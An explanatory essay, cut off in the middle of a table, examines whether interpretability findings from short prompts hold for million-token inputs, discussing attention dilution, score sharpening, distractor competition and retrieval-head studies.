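# Do interpretability findings from short prompts hold for language models reading a million tokens?

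## How a language model reads its input, and why its circuits were mapped on short prompts

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Engineers set the numbers by training the network on enormous quantities of writing. Nobody designs the resulting procedure or knows what it is when training ends. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it, by working out which parts of the network do what and how they pass information along. Most of the field's detailed findings come from prompts of a sentence or two, sometimes a page. The leading models of late 2026 accept about as much text as eight or ten novels, and a mechanism found in short prompts may or may not operate in inputs that long.

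### Tokens, layers and attention

Software splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A token can be a single character, a whole word or a fragment of a long word. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, so a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words. Google's promotional material equates a million tokens with up to 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code (Simons, 2026, *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*). The context length is the number of tokens in the model's input when it predicts the next one. The context window is the longest input a model accepts.

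Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily). Each layer in turn takes in the vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

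Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward network (MLP) and attention. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so the length of the input matters most there.

The units that do the moving are attention heads, and a model has anywhere from a hundred or so to many thousands of them. At every token a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current token against the key of every token so far, the current one included, and gets one attention score for each. The softmax turns those scores into weights:

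weight on token *j* = exp(*s_j*) / (exp(*s_1*) + exp(*s_2*) + … + exp(*s_n*))

Suppose three tokens score 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds up the three values in those proportions, and the result goes into the residual stream of the current token. Since the weights always sum to one, a head always copies something, and each extra token takes at least a sliver of weight from the others. (Queries and keys usually carry the token's position as well, which most current models encode by rotating them.)

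In each head, a token's query is compared with its own key and the key of every earlier token, so the hundredth token requires 100 comparisons and the millionth requires a million. An input of *T* tokens therefore produces *T*(*T* + 1)/2 query-key pairs per head, which is 5,050 for 100 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Text that is 10,000 times longer produces roughly 100 million times as many pairs. Models store the keys and values of tokens they have already processed, so they do not repeat all this work for each new token. The store grows only in proportion to the input's length, but in the standard design each new query must still be compared with every stored key.

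### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers have shown to produce a particular behaviour. The crudest way to look for one is ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what the model can no longer do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, did this with a needle test, in which the experimenter hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks the model to repeat it. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. When they masked the 50 heads that had most often copied from the needle, about 5% of the total, every model's score fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores far less. The argument depends on that control, because switching off enough of any network will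 break it. It also helps that one masked model still answered in fluent English, though it wrongly recommended the beach.

Ablation can show that a head matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching helps identify that information. The experimenter writes a clean prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of France is", and a corrupted prompt with the same structure but a different answer, such as "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter runs both and saves the internal activations, then reruns the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its counterpart from the corrupted run. If the logits shift from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component was carrying the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

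In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) show how this produces a circuit. They score each component by how much replacing it changes the difference between the logits for the right and wrong answers. They then keep the top-ranked components, freeze the rest at zero or an average value, and look for the smallest such set that still accounts for at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They use the ranking because testing every subset would take exponentially many runs. The resulting circuit is small, but it isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

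In one of their tasks, the field's standard example, the prompt is a string of 18 letters ending in Z and S, followed by the same string without the final S, which the model has to supply. Researchers usually credit this ability to the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Draye and colleagues trace the induction head to 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues.

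This takes two heads, in different layers. For simplicity, each letter here counts as one token. In an earlier layer, a head copies the identity of the previous token into each position, so the final S of the first string is marked as "preceded by Z". In a later layer, the induction head at the last Z of the prompt forms a query that matches this mark. The head therefore attends to the S and copies it forward as the prediction.

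That description doesn't limit how far back the earlier Z can be, which invites extrapolation to long inputs. But the evidence from a single repeated string is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't distinguish a head that matches content from one that attends a fixed number of steps back whatever the content. In the attention patterns that Draye and colleagues display, each token attends to a token at a fixed distance behind it. Both kinds of head would produce this pattern, since the repetition always puts the right letter the same number of steps back. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the gap, and vary it by a lot if the result is meant to apply to long inputs.

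Other findings concern what the activations contain, regardless of which heads put it there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will match something a person can name, such as a topic or a language. They also choose the length of the text used to train the SAE. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

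### Why the prompts stayed short

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) report in *Stream* that many recent studies explicitly leave inputs of more than 100 tokens to future work, including circuit-tracing work by Lindsey and colleagues. They make this claim in their introduction with three citations, not a survey of the field, but the experiments fit it. Draye and colleagues trained their modified GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and a larger model, OLMo-7B, on sequences of 512. Rosser and colleagues present their own method as a framework for million-token inputs, but they show needle tests at 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, and trace the path from the needle to the answer at 1,000. The ablations by Wu and colleagues are an exception for their date, because the tests used to select the heads ran from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. However, they identified a set of heads without mapping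 the connections between them.

Researchers mapped circuits on short prompts partly for practical reasons. Patching moves an activation from a position in one prompt to the same position in another, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. France and Italy are each one token, but the tokenizer may split Liechtenstein into several. Every later position would then be off, and the experimenter would be swapping one word's activation for its neighbour's. This is easy to check by eye in a ten-word template, but it is much harder to write two versions of a 300-page contract that differ in one clause and in nothing else that could affect the answer.

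A circuit diagram also has to be simple enough for a person to read. Draye and colleagues trained a four-layer toy model only to add two-digit numbers, and it added correctly but spread the information about each digit across every position in the input. To make attention simpler, they continued training existing models with a penalty on attention connections, until GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections and OLMo 0.44%, with almost no loss in prediction quality. The resulting diagrams are readable at 512 tokens, where 0.44% amounts to hundreds of connections per head. At a million tokens, the same fraction would be about two billion per head. The fraction might well shrink as the input grows, but they did not test that.

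Researchers also run out of memory on long inputs. Rosser and colleagues estimate that a single head's grid of attention weights takes 20 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Keeping the grids for all the heads of even a small model takes terabytes. Companies can serve inputs ten times longer because running a model does not require keeping the grids. A technique called FlashAttention computes each grid block by block, without ever holding the whole of it, and produces exactly the same output. Interpretability researchers, however, want the intermediate results that such software discards. Many of their methods also need at least one separate run for each component they examine, and each run takes more compute on a longer input.

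### What models can do with a million tokens

While circuit researchers stayed with short prompts, others measured how models behave on long ones, mostly with needle tests. The best-known pattern is "lost in the middle", a name from work by Liu and colleagues. A model retrieves facts well from the beginning and end of its input but poorly from the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U.

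Whether this still happens depends on the model. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, planted invented facts about fictional characters in Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, so that no model could answer from what it had learned in training. They varied the length of the text and the depth of the facts in ten steps each. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy followed a pronounced U-shaped curve. On questions that required an inference from the planted facts, it fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end. GPT-5 mini's performance fell sharply beyond 100,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the facts at every depth and scored 99% on plain retrieval with its full window of a million tokens. It was the only one of the four models with a window that long, so the study's favourable result at a million tokens comes from a single model.

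They also ran every test with an added instruction to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini's score on plain retrieval at its full 272,000 tokens fell from 89% to 72%. The text and the facts were the same, so some apparent failures to find the needle are refusals to answer. A needle score combines the two, so researchers need to separate them before using attention heads to explain it.

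Those were small models, and the frontier has moved on. About a million tokens is now the ordinary size of window among the leading companies:

- The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can take up 922,000.
- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation gives 1 million tokens, with up to 128,000 of output.
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon has 1,048,576 tokens, which the input, the model's written reasoning and its answer all share, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*. The cheaper Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts up to 1 million, as the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), states.
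- CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1 million as well.

These limits apply to the model, and an app built on it may allow less. Simons collected complaints from paying Gemini users that their chats lost track of earlier material long before reaching the advertised million tokens.

Retrieval from million-token inputs has improved very quickly. The usual measure is MRCR v2, a harder version of the needle test. In its eight-needle form, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the fifth, so finding a matching request is not enough. On inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% for the model and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, the two scored 100% and 91.5%. According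 to Anthropic figures repeated in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 crushes benchmarks with a 1M-token beta window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on the million-token version and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. Progress has been uneven, though, as CodingFleet reports 32.2% for Opus 4.7, the next model in that line.

Models do worse on tasks that chain several lookups together. In GraphWalks, another long-context test, a list of links between nodes fills the input, and the model answers questions about the network they form. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5, scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when asked which nodes link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. So a single lookup is close to solved at a million tokens but a sequence of lookups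 is not, and an account of how one head fetches one fact would explain only the single lookup.

Outsiders need a model's weights to ablate a head or patch an activation, and the companies keep the weights of these GPT and Claude models private. Much of that work therefore uses open models such as Google's Gemma 4 family, whose context windows run from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Google DeepMind reports that the best of them averages 66.4% on the eight-needle test at 128,000 tokens, well below GPT-6 Astra's score on inputs at least four times as long.

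## What it means for a finding to hold at greater length

Suppose a researcher finds an induction head on an 18-letter string and wants to know whether the finding holds for a whole novel. That could mean any of five things:

- Components: the heads that did the job on the short prompt still do it.
- Algorithm: they do it in the same way, say by matching content and not by looking a fixed number of steps back.
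- Strength: they do it as reliably.
- Completeness: no other part of the model has become necessary.
- Measurement: the tool that found the heads still gives a correct reading.

The same component can do a job at both lengths but do it less strongly at the greater one. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with a single attention head to pick the largest item from sets of at most 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16 and 12.4% of the time on sets of 16,384. There was only one head, so the component can't have changed, but its strength fell as the sets grew and its attention weight spread from the largest item over all the others.

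It is less clear whether the algorithm survived. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) repeats the training and finds small offsets in the network's scores that depend on an item's class. With 16 items, the priorities the network has to rank are rarely close enough for the offsets to matter. With thousands, the gaps between neighbouring priorities are smaller than the offsets, so the network ranks items by class instead. The description "it picks the largest" was therefore never quite right, but tests on sets of 16 could not have shown this.

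The components can change too. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares two families of models on three well-known circuits, including induction heads. In the Pythia models, where every head has its own keys and values, the circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads differed between easy and hard inputs. In the Qwen2.5 models, where groups of heads share keys and values, one or two heads accounted for most of each circuit's effect, and the circuits stayed stable. The comparison varied difficulty, not length, but it suggests that a list of heads found on short, easy prompts is considerably more likely to hold on other inputs in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

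In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) looked for the heads that fetch information from inputs of 128,000 tokens. An earlier method ranks heads by the attention weight they put on the right passage, but at that length the weights became too small for the computer's number format, which could easily have made working heads look inactive. Ranking heads by raw attention scores instead produced a very stable list.

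Completeness is the hardest of the five to check, because ablating the heads on a list tells you nothing about the heads that aren't on it. There are hints, though. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, could still recite 970 of them word for word, yet its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Fetching the text is evidently not the whole job. (They tested reciting and solving in separate runs, so the model may have fetched the problem when asked to recite it and failed to when asked to solve it.)

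### What grows when the input grows

Several things can change as a prompt gets longer. Each added token adds one more attention key, and tokens placed between a fact and the question about it increase the distance between them. Longer real text also tends to contain more passages that resemble the one the model needs, and often more people, variables or accounts to keep apart.

Each of these strains a different part of the model. More keys strain the softmax, and longer distances strain the encoding of position. Similar passages narrow the gap between the right key's attention score and the others. More items strain binding, the linking of each fact to the thing it is about. A prompt that repeats one sentence for 30,000 tokens adds almost nothing but keys and distance, while a ledger of the same length adds all four. Two experiments at 30,000 tokens may therefore have little in common.

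The model may have changed too. Developers often train a model on short texts first, then on longer ones to extend its context window. If a researcher finds a circuit in the original model at 500 tokens and looks for it in the extended model at 500,000, both the weights and the input have changed. Researchers can keep the weights constant by testing the extended model at both lengths.

### The case for transfer, and where it is weak

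The argument that findings from short prompts hold at greater length has three premises: a model's weights are the same at every length, attention heads select tokens by content, and the training that extends the context window changes little in the model. If all three are true, a head that retrieves the right word from a paragraph should also retrieve it from a million-token prompt.

A model's weights are the same at every length, but an attention head's output also depends on the softmax, whose denominator gains a term with every token. The same weights therefore compute a different function of a longer input. In some models, the attention scores also change. Qwen-7B, for example, multiplies them by a factor that grows with length once the input exceeds its training length.

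Some theory supports the premise about content. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) study inputs made of random background tokens plus a small number *k* of tokens that determine the answer. One example is the lookup that an induction head performs. They prove that an idealised attention head that learns on short inputs also succeeds on longer ones, provided *k* doesn't grow with the input. In experiments, real transformers generalised better to longer inputs when *k* was smaller.

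Two conditions limit that result. The first is that the proof assumes a form of locality, which the paper acknowledges real tasks typically violate. A lookup across a million tokens would violate it about as badly as possible. The second is that the filler consists of random background tokens, which are the easy kind. The paper also proves that if what the model learned differs from the true rule on any longer input, one can construct a set of long inputs on which the model fails, however well it did on short ones. So success at short lengths can't guarantee transfer without some assumption about what the long inputs contain.

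*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found similar circuits, such as induction heads, across models and scales. If training from scratch keeps producing the same kind of head, the small amount of further training used to extend a model's context seems unlikely to destroy it. I think this evidence is suggestive at best, because a kind of head can recur even if particular heads weaken or swap roles. Developers extend a model because it fails on long inputs, so a successful extension must change something. Ablating the same heads before and after extension would test directly whether they keep their roles, and retrieval heads, which copy a needed passage into the output, are the natural ones to test first.

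### How attention thins out

The trouble with the softmax is easiest to see in a worked example. One key holds the answer, and its score leads those of *N* − 1 equal rivals by a gap *g*. Dividing the softmax formula through by the leader's exponential gives

weight on the right key = 1 / (1 + (*N* − 1)*e*^(−*g*))

With a gap of 10, each rival carries only 1/22,026 of the leader's weight, which sounds negligible.

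| Tokens (*N*) | Weight on the right key when *g* = 10 | Gap needed to match the weight at *N* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 18.1 |

The head has the same scores in every row and still ranks the right key first, but at a million tokens 98% of what it copies comes from the rivals. To restore the right key's original attention weight, its score would have to rise by about 8.1, the natural logarithm of 999,999/299. The required increase grows by only 0.69 each time the input doubles, but a model with fixed parameters doesn't automatically provide it.

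Veličković and colleagues prove a general version. If all of a head's scores lie within a range δ, no token among *n* can receive a weight above *e*^δ/*n*. They also show that the scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary always lie within such a range, so every head that attends to the whole input must eventually spread its attention out as the input grows.

The theorem may not have much effect until the context is very long. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the heads of the small model Gemma 2B had an average range of 5.69. With that range, no token in a million could get more than 0.03% of the weight. But the head with the widest range, 14.78, could still give a single token 72%. If the ranges stay the same at a million tokens, the theorem seriously constrains the average head but hardly constrains the most selective one.

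The number of other tokens that score close to the right key also matters. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if *m* competing tokens score within Δ of the right key, its weight is at most 1/(1 + *m**e*^(−Δ)). If a fixed share of the input scores this close, the weight goes to zero as the input grows, and in this worst case the lead the right key needs grows with the logarithm of the input length. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, look at the highest score among the competing tokens, which rises slowly as their number grows. They find that the lead must grow at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of effective distractors, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the input.

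Gao and colleagues measured how strongly different kinds of text compete with the answer for attention. In Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the passage with the answer scored 7 to 10 units higher than repetitive filler, but only 2 or 3 units higher than passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. Those on-topic passages scored an average of 5.83 units higher than the filler, so each of their tokens drew as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler. At that rate, 3,000 tokens of on-topic text without the answer would draw as much attention as a million tokens of "the grass is green".

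What does a head lose when its attention thins out? An experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the information is still in the stored keys and values. They planted a single bug in a code repository and showed the model between 5 and 10,000 lines around it. Accuracy fell sharply as the excerpt grew. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped on short excerpts but barely on long ones, which fits their proof that a written token can carry no more of the needle's signal than its own attention to the needle lets through. They then froze the stored keys and values and briefly trained only the weights that produce queries, on the very input the model was reading. Qwen3-4B gained 12.6 and 14.1 points on average on parts of two long-text benchmarks. The stored text was the same before and after, so better queries must have found something that was already there. (More code also means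 more similar code, so the bug task doesn't isolate the number of keys.)

### Sharpening scores as the input grows

The obvious fix is to multiply every attention score by a factor that grows with length. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposes log *n* for an input of *n* tokens. In the worked example, a factor proportional to log *n* that equals 1 at 300 tokens reaches 2.4 at a million. This widens the gap to 24.2, and the right key gets essentially all the weight. In the paper's translation tests, the factor helped significantly when models were trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, but it made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

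A gap of 24.2 is more than the 18.1 the example needs, and too much sharpening is also harmful. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified attention layer in which all tokens are about equally similar. If the sharpening factor is too small, every token attends to everything and the tokens' vectors collapse towards one direction, while if it is too large, each token attends only to itself and the layer moves no information between tokens. The boundary between these two outcomes grows as log *n*.

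Other analyses had put the boundary at the square root of log *n*, and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, uses roughly the square of log *n*. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile these by counting how many keys score close to the top. For each distance *t* below the top score, they take the logarithm of the number of keys within that distance and divide it by *t*. The critical factor is the largest result. In the worked example, every competing key scores 10 units below the top, so the critical factor is ln(*N*)/10, or 0.57 at 300 tokens and 1.38 at a million. An ordinary head multiplies its scores by 1, so it is on the sharp side of the boundary at 300 tokens and on the diffuse side at a million.

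The power of log *n* also varies between real models. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat predicted text best with a power of 2 to 2.5 when the input exceeded its training length of 8,192 tokens. In a small GPT model that learned a separate factor for each position, the factors followed a power of 0.4 to 0.5.

There is decent evidence that some growing factor helps. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, a sharpness setting tuned for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 or more. A setting that grew with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size up to 364 cards. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that a fixed factor of 1.5 improved needle tests on longer inputs and that a growing factor improved them more. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) reports that its own length-dependent rescaling let models handle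 inputs at least 16 times longer than those in training.

Adding the factor to a trained model is riskier. When Gao and colleagues sharpened Llama-3.1-8B's attention by about a tenth at run time, accuracy fell with every mix of filler, probably because the rest of the model had adapted to the original setting. Veličković and colleagues tried a rule that sharpens attention when it looks too diffuse. It raised their toy network's accuracy on 16,384 items from 12.4% to 14.0%, and in Gemma 2B they had to fine-tune the model with the rule in place. The small gain in the toy network is about what we would expect if the wrong item often had the top score, because sharpening shifts attention toward whichever item already scores highest.

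### Neutral filler against competing statements

This leaves open whether ordinary long inputs contain enough rivals to matter. Liu (2026; not the Liu behind "lost in the middle") tested that directly in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random depth and ends by asking for the code. Liu held the length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the text around it. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was statements in the same form, giving codes for nouns drawn from a list of 51.

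Competing filler reduced accuracy far more than neutral filler did. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only model that Liu ran with every kind of filler up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral filler, but was between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing filler from 8,000 tokens on. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers typically lowered the probability of the right code by less than 1%, while competing statements lowered it by a factor of more than 100. Three of the four other models, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, also stayed accurate with neutral filler up to 4,000 tokens. The fourth, OLMo-2-1B, dropped to 0.91 at about 2,000.

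Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. Among inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a statement and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Codes for other nouns lowered accuracy very little.

If a text gives two codes for the river and doesn't mark either as correct, the question has no right answer, and a sensible reader would split their confidence evenly. With one conflict, an even split would halve the probability of 4821, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell to about a quarter. The number of conflicts grew with length, to about 50 at 32,000 tokens. An even split there would leave about a fiftieth, and Liu measured about a hundredth. A good part of the loss at 32,000 tokens therefore comes from the question having no right answer. Every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so Liu didn't measure the effect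 of statements that were similar but not conflicting at those lengths.

The attention measurements are more directly relevant to circuits. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt and recorded their average attention to it in longer ones. This average fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31 when competing filler surrounded the evidence. Across 126,473 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, it accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length accounted for 2% to 8%. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, attention accounted for about a third of the variation and length for 2% to 3% on the two models with windows that long.

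Heads chosen on a short prompt were still informative at 32,000 tokens, which supports the claim about components, but they attended much less to the evidence. Liu didn't search for heads that become important only in long inputs, so completeness remains untested. Comparing attention with length as explanations for the losses is also slightly unfair to length, because the lengths in each analysis differ by at most a factor of four. In inputs without a conflict, the losses were small, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of them. Liu also never intervened on the attention, so the result is a correlation, and restoring the heads' attention to the evidence might not restore the answer.

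I would be careful about extending "length is cheap" to a million tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until attention to the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A head with the worked example's gap of 10 would still give the evidence a weight of 0.40 at 32,768 tokens, but that weight would fall to 0.35 at about 41,000 tokens and to 0.02 by a million. We would therefore expect flat accuracy up to 32,000 tokens whether or not accuracy falls at greater lengths.

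### Does length hurt on its own?

Du and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and padding in between. When they replaced essays with blank spaces as the padding, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost accuracy on every task. Then they masked the padding so that no token could attend to it, but it still took up positions. This removed the extra keys and the competing text, leaving only the distance between the problem and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 50 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list. Mistral lost between 7.9 and 34 points.

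Liu reproduced the effect on MMLU with two other models, then added the missing control, a comparison of masked and visible filler. In the code-lookup task at 32,000 tokens, masking the neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. Masking makes the position numbers of the remaining text jump from, say, 40 to 30,040, which does not occur in training. The masking experiment therefore measures the effect of this gap at least as much as the effect of length.

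I think Liu is right about masking, but that doesn't refute Du and colleagues' case. They also put blank spaces before the problem, so that it sat right next to the question with no gap in the numbering, and accuracy still fell by up to 20%. However, blank spaces are an odd filler. In Liu's MMLU test at 4,096 tokens, they cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Liu reports no MMLU results with visible neutral text beyond that length, so the question is still open for reasoning over longer inputs. The effect also depends on the model, as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added their three numbers perfectly across 30,000 spaces.

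Studies with more realistic documents give mixed evidence. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) finds that competition between passages hurts the model: it recovers more answers when the closest competitors are replaced with less relevant passages, with the number of passages fixed and their total length nearly unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that at 128,000 tokens, most of the harm from on-topic filler usually came early. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, making the first 10% of the filler on-topic caused 58% of the total drop.

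But another of their experiments fits poorly with Liu's finding. They started with 131,000 tokens, of which about 26,000 were on-topic distractors and the rest random Wikipedia passages, and removed only random passages. Accuracy rose, and down to 47,000 tokens the gain was about the same as when they started with the reverse mixture and removed on-topic passages. The number of on-topic distractors never changed, so competition from them alone can't explain the gain. Random encyclopedia text may compete more than Liu's random numbers do, or the number of keys may start to matter somewhere above 32,000 tokens. Repeating Liu's neutral condition at 128,000 tokens would help to decide between these explanations.

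### Separating reasoning depth from length

Longer tasks also tend to need more steps. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave models small logic programs and asked whether a statement followed. One rule might be that employees may access a system if they have approval and training, and another that approval requires verification, with the chain ending in plain facts. As the depth, or number of rules in the longest chain, rose from 0 to 22, the median program grew from 133 tokens to 62,000. GPT-5.5, the best of eight models from early 2026, fell to 67% accuracy at depth 20, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance at depth 22, with more than nine tenths of its context window unused.

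In a statistical model of these results, length explained nearly everything and depth almost nothing. That result is unreliable because length and depth had a correlation of 0.97, so their effects couldn't be separated. A follow-up experiment brought the correlation to zero by using 50 new programs, with a median length of about 2,600 tokens, and questions at six depths about each one. On four open models, an increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of a correct answer by about 42%, and the same increase in depth cut them by about 30%.

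At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is on the list. The four models averaged 99% on these questions when the program had 133 tokens and 86% when it had 2,600. Liu found no effect of length alone at this scale, and this drop isn't clear evidence of one, because the extra tokens are facts and rules in the same notation. Each program also includes facts about a second set of objects that closely copy those about the first, so a longer program has more keys, more near-copies and more items to keep apart. The experiment separates depth from these other things that grow with length, but doesn't separate them from one another.

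## Retrieval heads

Training a model further to extend its context window could change which of its heads retrieve information. Researchers have looked for this change among retrieval heads, which find the needed passage in the input and copy it into the output. Wu and colleagues coined the term in 2024 and devised a score for how much each head in a model copies.

### Scoring heads for copying

The score comes from needle tests. As the model writes its answer one token at a time, Wu and colleagues record which input token gets the largest weight from each head. A head copies a token when its largest weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is writing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

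retrieval score = needle tokens the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each of the ten words is one token, and the model repeats the phrase correctly. When the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", one head's largest attention weight is on the matching word in the input. At the other seven steps, its largest weight is on the first token of the prompt. The head copies three of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.3.

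The retrieval score depends only on which token gets the most attention, not on how much it gets. A head that gives the right token 2% of its attention gets full credit if no other token has more, while a head that gives it 40% gets no credit if the first token of the prompt has 41%. So when attention is spread thinly over a long input, a head can in principle keep a perfect retrieval score while passing on very little of the needle.

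Wu and colleagues tested every model using three needles, each with its own question and background text. They tested each needle at 10 depths for each of 20 lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and averaged each head's scores over the 600 tests. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is at least 0.1. In every model, 3% to 6% of the heads met this threshold, whether the model had 6 or 34 billion parameters. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything.

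Some retrieval heads copy text more often than others. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker ones copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". Masking the strongest heads made the models give partial answers, which mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Masking more heads, up to the 50 described earlier, made the models invent answers more often. Masking retrieval heads also lowered one model's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

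### The same heads before and after extension

Wu and colleagues then compared each head's score in a base model with its score in models derived from it, including the 80,000-token version of Llama-2-7B. The correlation was above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 between models from different families.

This correlation is the best evidence that findings about retrieval heads transfer to longer inputs. Extending a model starts from its existing weights, so every head in the extended model has a counterpart in the original. If the extra training had developed a new mechanism for long inputs, the high scores would have moved to other heads. The base Llama-2-7B has a window of only about 4,000 tokens. Most of its successful copying presumably took place on inputs shorter than that, so the correlation is close to a comparison between short and long inputs.

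A correlation of 0.8 accounts for only 64% of the variation in scores, so a few important heads could still weaken or take on new functions. Averaging over lengths also hides changes with length, since a head that copies everything at 5,000 tokens and nothing at 45,000 gets a middling score. The tests stop at 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of a million, so they don't show which heads copy at 500,000 tokens or how much attention those heads still give the needle.

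Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, repeated the comparison with models that they trained themselves. They first trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144, which is 64 times longer. They built three versions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which differ in the width of their heads (the number of entries in each query, key and value), and trained each version three times. The averages were:

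| Head width | Retrieval heads before long training | After | Present both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

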